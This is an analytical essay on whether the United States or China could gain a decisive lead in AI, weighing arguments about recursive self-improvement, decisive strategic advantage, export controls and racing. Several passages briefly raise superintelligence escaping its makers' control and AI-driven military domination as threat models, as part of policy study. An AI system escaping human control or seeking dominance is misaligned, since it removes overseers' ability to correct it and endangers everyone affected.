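# Can the United States or China Gain a Decisive Lead in AI, or Does Social Cohesion Matter More?

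## What a lead in AI means and how the contest came to be called a race

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians, executives and journalists commonly call their rivalry a race. American companies build the most capable models. Chinese companies are some months behind, charge far less and publish many of their models for anyone to use. Some American officials expect the winner to gain a permanent advantage. Other analysts doubt that there is anything to win, and a few care more about how AI affects the societies that adopt it than about the technology itself. These groups disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "ahead" to mean different things.

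### Four things to lead in

A lead in AI usually means a lead in model capability, where one country's companies have AI models that can do harder work than anyone else's. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. They are called general because the same model can write software, draft a contract and work through a mathematical proof. The frontier moves quickly. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, small models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family can run on an iPhone and perform at about the level frontier models had reached a year earlier.

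Most American developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. Many Chinese developers instead release open-weight models. They publish the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and run the model. When a country's companies do this, its rivals can use the models too.

Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and power) that developers use to train models, run them and experiment. A country can be strong in one of these components and weak in another. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the extra power is little use without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks.

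American policy accounts for part of that shortage. An export control on chips requires a company to get a government licence before selling certain chips to buyers in a given country. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Washington first restricted individual firms, then limited China's access to advanced chips, the equipment that makes them and technical support. The policy has since loosened. In December 2025, according to Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction*, the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. A month later it stopped refusing licences by default and began reviewing applications case by case.

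Deployment is the spread of AI use through a country's firms, government and armed forces. A country with second-best models can lead in deployment if its factories and hospitals start using those models sooner. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan sees something similar among Chinese developers, who are short of chips and steered by Beijing, and so compete in areas other than raw capability.

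Military use is narrower, and it requires more than a good model. Someone has to build the model into drones, intelligence work or planning, test it there, and teach officers when to distrust it.

People in Washington often conflate these four. Qian writes that when someone points out that American models are ahead, the reply begins "but China" and turns to Chinese electricity, engineers or adoption. Qian thinks most of these have little bearing on who leads at the frontier. That is persuasive for electricity, because China is clearly short of chips. The argument won't persuade people who never thought the contest was about the frontier.

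### Temporary, durable and decisive leads

A temporary lead lasts months. Cursor, a program for writing software, lets users choose among several companies' models. According to Asia Society, the most-used model on Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

A durable lead is one that the follower fails to close for years. Advanced chips are the clearest example. Four years after the first broad American export controls, Qian still calls chips and memory the binding constraint on China. But a durable lead may be too small to let the leader dominate anyone, and better chips have not so far let the United States dictate terms to China.

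A decisive lead would give its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological and military superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. The clearest example concerns nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile. Either would leave the rival unable to retaliate. Nobody has such a system, and the political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper also cites, expects countermeasures to thwart it.

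How long a lead lasts and how much it lets the leader do are separate questions. A country could stay ahead for twenty years without being able to coerce anyone, and a lead of a few months could in principle be decisive if its holder used it in time. Politicians who call a lead insurmountable, meaning that the follower cannot close it whatever it does, have still not explained what the leader gains from it. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, no one had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied that a larger lead is always better.

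### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

In March 2016 a Google program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, at the board game Go. More than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, an account from Donald Trump's first term, quotes the technologist Kai-Fu Lee on the "artificial intelligence fever" that followed in China. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030.

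In the opening lines of *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council included the aim to "build China's first-mover advantage". A later passage, which *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes, calls on China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. These passages suggest that the idea of a race was not purely American. They expressed ambitions, however. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) introduces the plan as an "aspirational document", and the State Council itself listed a lack of high-end chips among the reasons why China lagged.

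American companies took up the theme quickly. The fullest history of how they did so is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by Yi-Ling Liu published in May 2026 in Transformer, an outlet that covers AI policy. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors wanted a bigger military budget for AI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into its military fastest will win. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

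Under President Biden, the goal of the race became artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022, a general concern about misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". In October 2022 the administration imposed its sweeping export controls. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, three ideas became popular in policy circles: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance.

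Officials spoke more plainly in private than in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 summary by reporters at the news site Axios of their background conversations with Biden's senior staff. According to the summary, the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Rendall and colleagues note that by then the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

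President Trump's second administration kept the word "race" but changed much of its meaning. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was repeating "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring a race for "global dominance". But several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, winning meant that the world would run on American technology rather than Chinese. The choice of goal affects chip policy, because a government that fears a Chinese AGI withholds chips, while one that wants the world to depend on American products has a reason to sell them.

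Two statements in September 2026 treated winning in AI as decisive. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Breitbart News event that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He added that if China pulled away on AI, nothing else would matter, including the large American defence budget, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Five days later, in Doonbeg, Ireland, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he had been asked whether the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said the day before that it should.

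Neither Bessent nor Trump explained how a lead in AI would settle everything else, and both were trying to win a domestic argument. The Straits Times interpreted Bessent's remarks as a message to Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Trump was dismissing a call for restraint.

### Salesmanship and belief

The Transformer investigation focuses on this pattern of citing China to settle questions about American policy. According to a New Yorker account that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way, and asked for billions of dollars in public funding. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration invited comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every request, including one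 for looser copyright rules for training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, arguing that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Palantir and Scale AI, which had urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter the Chinese threat, won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively.

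Lobbyists used the same argument in 2025 to push for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article from the legal publication Lawfare reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire. Politicians of both parties accepted the premise. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell each spoke of beating China.

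The most damaging evidence against the race framing is that companies with opposed interests drew opposite conclusions from the premise that America must win. Since people use this premise to support whatever they already wanted, a listener learns very little about China from it. Anthropic wants tight chip controls so that America wins, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, holds that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that Sacks cited the need to win when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

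The speakers may still have been sincere. Liu grants that some of them are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and the Biden officials are the best example, since they were blunter about China in background talks than in public. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the 2022 export controls, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Amodei says he wants a long lead because it would leave room for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development to make time for safety work. It would be strange to ask for that if his only aim were to sell more AI. The argument also has supporters outside the industry. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, warns with a co-author in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* that China could race ahead unless America spreads AI through its economy and government.

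The same person can also be motivated by both profit and conviction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy. This connection hardly discredits Transformer's article, since the article is critical of that policy.

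Americans' motives do not show whether China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Liu's article, argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Good evidence supports part of this. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would have to.

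But public documents are weak evidence about secret plans, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Chinese commentators also care who leads. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Refusing to let a rival dominate is a different aim from getting there first, though policymakers in Washington may find the two hard to tell apart. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that an American sprint could change that.

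Many officials and AI executives believe that the country that gets furthest ahead in AI could gain an advantage its rival can never undo. Sceptics reply that leads in AI last only months, and that a nuclear-armed state has ways to respond to a rival that pulls further ahead. Others think the society that absorbs AI without breaking apart will have the long-run advantage. The journalist Mike Elgan takes a similar view in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact* (2026), where he suggests that the winner may be the country with the "least damaged population".

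## The case that one country could gain a decisive lead

Several researchers and executives have tried to supply the explanation that Bessent and Trump left out. They mostly rely on the same four premises:

1. AI systems begin to do AI research, and AI improves faster as a result.
2. A lead of a few months then becomes a large gap in ability.
3. The gap gives the leading country far better weapons, far stronger cyber power or far faster economic growth.
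4. The leader uses that power to stop its rival from catching up.

If all four hold, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents also assume that the leader can control the AI it builds. Researchers who doubt this often agree that AI will improve very quickly. But they expect superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) to escape its makers' control, whichever country builds it.

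### How a few months could become a large gap

AI research needs people to think of ideas, write code and interpret experiments, and only a limited number of people can do it well. If AI could do this work, a company could run as many AI researchers as its computers allowed, and each new model would be a better researcher than the last. A shortage of chips or electricity might then hold progress back. Proponents reply that AI could also speed up the design and production of chips.

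A small lead might then matter because faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in ability. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them six months behind, and AI ability on some measure doubles every six months. The leader's AI is always twice as capable as the follower's. If AI-accelerated research cuts the doubling time to one month and the follower stays six months behind, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable, because ability doubles six times in six months.

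In this example, the follower always reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. If progress later slows down, the gap in capability closes. The leader would have a few months to use its advantage.

Some people make the stronger claim that the follower would fall further behind even when the gap is measured in months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this argument most clearly. A company with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to improve its models. As the models take over more of the research, the company with the most compute also has the most and the best researchers. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead.

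### Bostrom and Aschenbrenner

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought that whether one project gained this advantage depended on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period researchers call the takeoff. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any rival had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either result.

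In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the United States and China and added a timeline. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains that Aschenbrenner forecasts by "counting OOMs", or orders of magnitude. Each is a tenfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it. By extending past trends, he found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

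Aschenbrenner then expected automated researchers to fit about ten years of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *Summary of Situational Awareness* says he expected superintelligence about one year after AGI. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, which is why he wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

The *three main doctrines* paper collects Aschenbrenner's predictions about what the leader could develop, including superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought these would overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that armies without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

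Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would not have to use any of this. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on its spread. The deal depends on Chinese leaders recognising that they have lost before they do anything drastic, and Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects. He expected China to be a formidable competitor, so he was urging the United States to try to win rather than predicting that it would.

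Mateusz, in a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that people in this debate tend to treat as one. The first two are that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, and that it would be good for the United States to be the country that has it. The other two are that the United States could get there soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that racing is its best option even if China responds by racing too. Advocates of racing usually argue only for the last claim and take the rest for granted.

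The idea reached official advice only five months after Aschenbrenner's manuscript, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission for citing no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

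### Amodei's case for keeping a lead over China

Amodei has made the most influential recent version of the argument, usually more cautiously than Aschenbrenner. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, when many people had concluded that American chip controls were failing. Amodei argued that cheaper training does not make chips less important, because developers are always finding cheaper ways to train a model of a given quality and they spend the savings on training better models. He estimated that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices.

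Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have enough chips, but thought that whether Chinese companies did would depend on export controls.

If China got the chips, both countries would have such AI, but Amodei thought China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Amodei said it was unclear whether this would last, but he saw a possibility that, because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

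His warning about parity depends on China's factories and on what Beijing would do with the technology, not on AI improving itself, so someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is far-fetched could still accept it. But the warning also raises a difficulty for the rest of his case, because if a strong industrial base could turn equal AI into a commanding lead, it might also make up for somewhat worse AI.

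Anthropic had been bolder in an earlier pitch deck, which the *three main doctrines* paper quotes. The company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This prediction was about companies rather than countries, and it concerned the generations of models after 2026, so nobody can check it yet.

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 is more precise. The company argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stops chip smuggling, closes off China's access to American chips in foreign data centres and prevents Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. China would then not have the abilities of 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030. The paper describes "an ongoing contest for advantage", with no finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic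 is therefore claiming that a durable lead is possible, which is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's.

Anthropic's best example of why such a lead matters is computer security. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. The developers of the Firefox web browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months could plausibly matter here, because it gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The advantage is temporary unless the next model gives the same country a new one.

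By September 2026 Amodei thought the first premise had started to come true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This alarmed him, and he called for pacing. But in a passage Qian quotes, he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, so he wanted that lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked governments to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation.

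Amodei's strongest statement about military power, in the same essay, is his warning that a Chinese lead would leave China able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He did not say how large that lead would have to be. He also did not say that an American lead of the same size would let the United States dominate China, though his reasoning seems to apply equally to both.

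In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. In January 2025 he had thought that AI that improves AI might turn a temporary American lead into a durable one. Companies that obeyed the limit would gain less from this effect, and the American lead would depend more on chips.

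### A decisive advantage without a sudden jump

Many people reject the argument because they expect AI to improve steadily, with several companies close together and no single breakthrough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied in a 2019 post, *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage*. He accepted, for the sake of argument, AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster.

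Kokotajlo argued by analogy with history. Industrial countries often defeated opponents whose technology was some decades older, without any sudden jump in technology. Suppose a 30-year lead was enough. A country could build an equivalent lead in three years if progress were ten times faster, and in less than four months if progress were a hundred times faster.

The argument has a gap, because the follower might speed up too. Suppose that in the industrial era the leading country was typically five years ahead of its rival, and that this was too little to be decisive. If research and imitation (copying, spying and hiring away staff) both become ten times faster, the lead shrinks to six months. Those six months contain as much progress as the five years did, so the leader is no better off. Kokotajlo's conclusion follows only if research speeds up more than imitation does. He later wrote that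 one of the post's key arguments was flawed. The post is therefore better evidence that a gradual takeoff could give one country a decisive lead than that it probably would.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson (2025), a researcher at Forethought, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* whether the country that leads in AI could grow until its economy dwarfed the rest of the world's. That would give the country a decisive advantage without it having to attack or threaten anyone.

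One country could not gain a decisive lead under ordinary growth. If two economies have sizes of 60 and 40 and each grows by 5 percent a year, both will double in about 14 years, to 120 and 80. The larger one will still have 60 percent of the total, and it will keep that share as long as the two growth rates stay equal.

AGI might change this because it would let a country turn wealth into more workers. Today a country that doubles its output does not double its number of engineers. If AI and robots did the work, a richer country could build more of them, and they would produce more goods and inventions, which would pay for still more AI and robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew, which economists call superexponential growth.

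Suppose, for illustration, that each economy's growth rate in percent is always a tenth of its size. The economy of 60 starts growing at 6 percent a year and the economy of 40 at 4 percent, and both rates rise as the economies grow. If growth is continuous, an economy that starts at size S reaches S ÷ (1 − S × t ÷ 1000) after t years. The table shows the result.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
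|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The two economies diverge very little in the first five years, and nearly all of the gap opens at the end. The formula makes the larger economy infinite before the end of year 17, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow at some point. The size of the lead depends heavily on when that happens. If both economies returned to equal, constant growth after ten years, the leader would keep 69 percent of the total. That would make it much richer than its rival but would hardly give it control of the world.

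The table also treats each economy as if it grew only from its own resources. If the smaller country could buy or copy the larger one's technology, it would benefit from the leader's growth, and the ratio between them would grow more slowly or stop growing. Davidson considers trade and the spread of technology for this reason. According to Forethought's summary of the article, the leading country could produce more than 99 percent of global output, "but only if it was trying hard to do so". It would probably have to keep its best technology to itself. The United States currently wants to sell AI to as much of the world as it can, which would help other economies grow too.

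An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is more confident than Davidson, and thinks even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it entered an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps only months, ahead of them. The commenter argues that people leak, spy and copy at a human pace, while the leader's research would run at the pace of machines. If this is right, it would fill the gap in Kokotajlo's argument, but it assumes that the followers have no capable AI of their own to help them copy. The commenter also assumes that no one attacks or successfully blockades the leader, and Davidson leaves military intervention out of his analysis. But other governments would have years of economic statistics to warn them.

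### Which premises carry the most weight

The argument depends most on the premise that a lead of a few months will grow into a large one. If AI speeds up research in both countries and they stay close together, the one behind gets the new weapons and faster growth soon after the leader, and neither can dominate. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." His conclusion follows only if AI changes enough in six to nine months for one side to do something the other cannot counter.

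The gap also has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Anthropic expects governments to field a new model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for hacking, since the model is most of the weapon. It is much less plausible for Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors, which, as Bauschard points out, require finding minerals, building factories and training units. If that took three years, a one-year lead would not be enough unless AI also sped up the work.

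Researchers can already measure how much AI speeds up AI research, how many months Chinese models trail American ones, whether that lag is growing, and how the two countries' chip supplies compare. Evidence about how easily rivals copy each other is harder to interpret, because AI might change how copying works. A report by the research organisation RAND contrasts two views of what AGI would do. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the leader's early advantage wears away, as they did with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader entrenches its position permanently. RAND notes that people often argue about this from competing intuitions.

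The claims about weapons and growth concern machines that nobody has built, so their supporters rely on comparisons. The *three main doctrines* paper quotes Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. Bauschard thinks Amodei leaves out too many steps between a Chinese lead in AI and Chinese military domination, and calls the argument "an incomplete link chain". That criticism is fair for the passage about drones. Aschenbrenner fills in more steps, but naming weapons that superintelligence might invent does not show that a country could have them ready before its rival caught up.

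The last premise is about what governments would choose to do, which measurements of AI models cannot settle. An American president with a large enough lead could threaten China, attack its data centres, offer it Aschenbrenner's deal or do nothing. Chinese leaders could also act before the American lead became decisive.

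## The case that no lead will last or settle the contest

Sceptics reject this argument on several grounds, and people often confuse three of them: that any lead in AI closes quickly, that even a lasting lead would not let one state dominate another, and that the contest has no end point. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but he still thinks the most likely outcome is that neither country wins outright.

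### Leads that close within months

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes what he calls the "durable lead assumption". He mainly opposes the idea that the United States should drop safety rules to stay ahead. Dropping them makes sense, he argues, only if moving faster now opens a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. People who expect such a gap usually cite the billions of dollars that a frontier data centre costs and the export controls on chips. They also note that customers who have built an American model into their software would find it expensive to switch.

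Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank even though the United States had far more money and chips. In 2024 American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment and Chinese companies $9.3 billion, and the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Yet the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

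He thinks several things helped Chinese companies catch up. Reaching a given level of performance became much cheaper. Matching OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. Developers also released about two-thirds of the large general models of 2023 openly. Researchers took what they knew with them when they changed jobs, which trade-secret law does little to prevent.

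Dan Wang (2025) puts more weight on the movement of people in his *2025 letter*, an annual essay on China and technology. Many researchers at American companies earned their degrees at Chinese universities. Wang acknowledges that many of them prefer to stay for the better pay and access to more chips, but some may leave because of Trump's immigration policy or because they miss their families. He recalls Qian Xuesen, a Caltech professor whom the United States deported early in the Cold War and who then built missiles for China.

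The benchmark scores are the weakest part of Abiri's case. They stop in February 2025, and a gap of 0.3 points on an exam may mean that two models are equally capable, or only that the exam has become too easy to show how they differ. Falling costs also help the leader, as Amodei argued after DeepSeek released R1.

Chinese companies could also match every American model within half a year and never catch up, which would leave the United States with a small but durable lead. Wang describes the Chinese models as sometimes a bit closer to the American ones and sometimes a bit further away. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, still put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

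Wang expects something like this to continue even if an American company builds superintelligence first. Chinese companies would probably follow closely, and unless the American advantage was immediately decisive, he doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on the technology, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". Lawfare similarly argues that even before the digital era, weapons spread quickly to any country able to build them, and that software is easier to copy than a weapon.

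How long the contest will last matters for chip policy now. Wang points out that if American controls push China to develop its own chips, that makes little difference to someone who expects the contest to end in a few years, but over decades the United States may have helped create the competitor it feared.

Defenders of the decisive-lead view can reasonably reply that all this evidence of catching up comes from a period when research was done by people, who publish, gossip and change jobs. If AI did most of the research inside one company, fewer people would understand the newest methods well enough to carry them elsewhere. The company could also keep its best model for its own use, and rivals cannot distil a model without querying it. The record since 2023 is therefore little guide to what would happen next, as Wang concedes with the word "unless". He mentions in his letter that an AI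 past some threshold could become superintelligent within weeks or hours, and in that case his prediction would probably fail.

The answer weakens the sceptics' evidence but offers little evidence for the other side. Nobody has seen a lead grow because AI did the research, and Chinese companies would presumably have their own AI systems to do research, a little worse than the American ones.

Governments can also change how fast a follower catches up. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Feldman write that the United States can make catching up harder or easier, mainly by tightening or loosening export controls. A forecast based on the last few years therefore assumes that policy stays roughly as it was. Trump's decision to allow H200 chip sales to China should, if anything, make the sceptics' forecast more likely to come true.

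Abiri allows for one case in which a short lead would matter a great deal. If a single year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence, he writes, giving up safety rules might be rational. In that case, what the leader could do before its rivals caught up would matter more than how soon they did.

### Whether a lasting lead would be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the paper on nuclear weapons and superintelligence discussed earlier, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is against a country's own interest, even for the likely winner. For much of the paper they accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, and then they ask whether that is true.

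Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that once a country reaches a certain level, it could dominate any rival even one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and robotics is improving too slowly for AI to build them quickly. The leader would need an advantage big enough to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent, which a slightly better model would not provide.

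A lead that wide is hard to gain. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so each advance takes the leader more effort, while the follower can learn from existing models, for instance by distillation. The paper acknowledges that AI that finds more efficient training methods might get around this.

The follower could also steal the leader's model by copying its trained parameters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a security scale from 1 to 5, on which a company at level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally place AI companies at 2 or 3, and a company could not reach 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. If theft failed, a government that feared subjugation might sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National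 Security* suggests that China, facing this choice, might try limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centres, chip factories and research facilities.

Theft would only partly offset a lead, because a thief gets the model without the chips to run many copies of it, and the stolen version is out of date as soon as the leader trains the next one. Sabotage would work faster but risk a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of these considerations is conclusive, since AI may help companies defend their systems and nobody knows how far a frightened government would go.

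One objection is that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone had time to steal or bomb anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and that very fast, careless development makes loss of control more likely. This gives the leader a good reason to fear an explosion, but it doesn't show that the follower would keep up with one, so the objection still stands if the leader keeps control.

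The paper uses a simple game to show how these doubts affect the case for racing. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes for one country, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

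On the advocates' numbers, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and get 2 when they could have got 3 by both holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and the 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

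But racing still does better if the rival races, scoring 1 rather than 0, and it never does worse. The tie at 3 is also the paper's judgement, and someone a little more confident in a decisive advantage would score racing higher there. The game alone therefore doesn't make the case for restraint. That case also depends on a claim the paper goes on to defend, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If that is true, the choice is closer to one between 3 for holding back and 1 for racing. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

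A country with a large lead would still have to use it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what good it would do the United States to reach AGI a year or two before China if it then stood by while China caught up. Alvin Graylin writes in the Asia Society article that the United States' head start could vanish within weeks or months unless it was willing to use an untested superintelligence in an all-out surprise attack, which would bring devastating retaliation.

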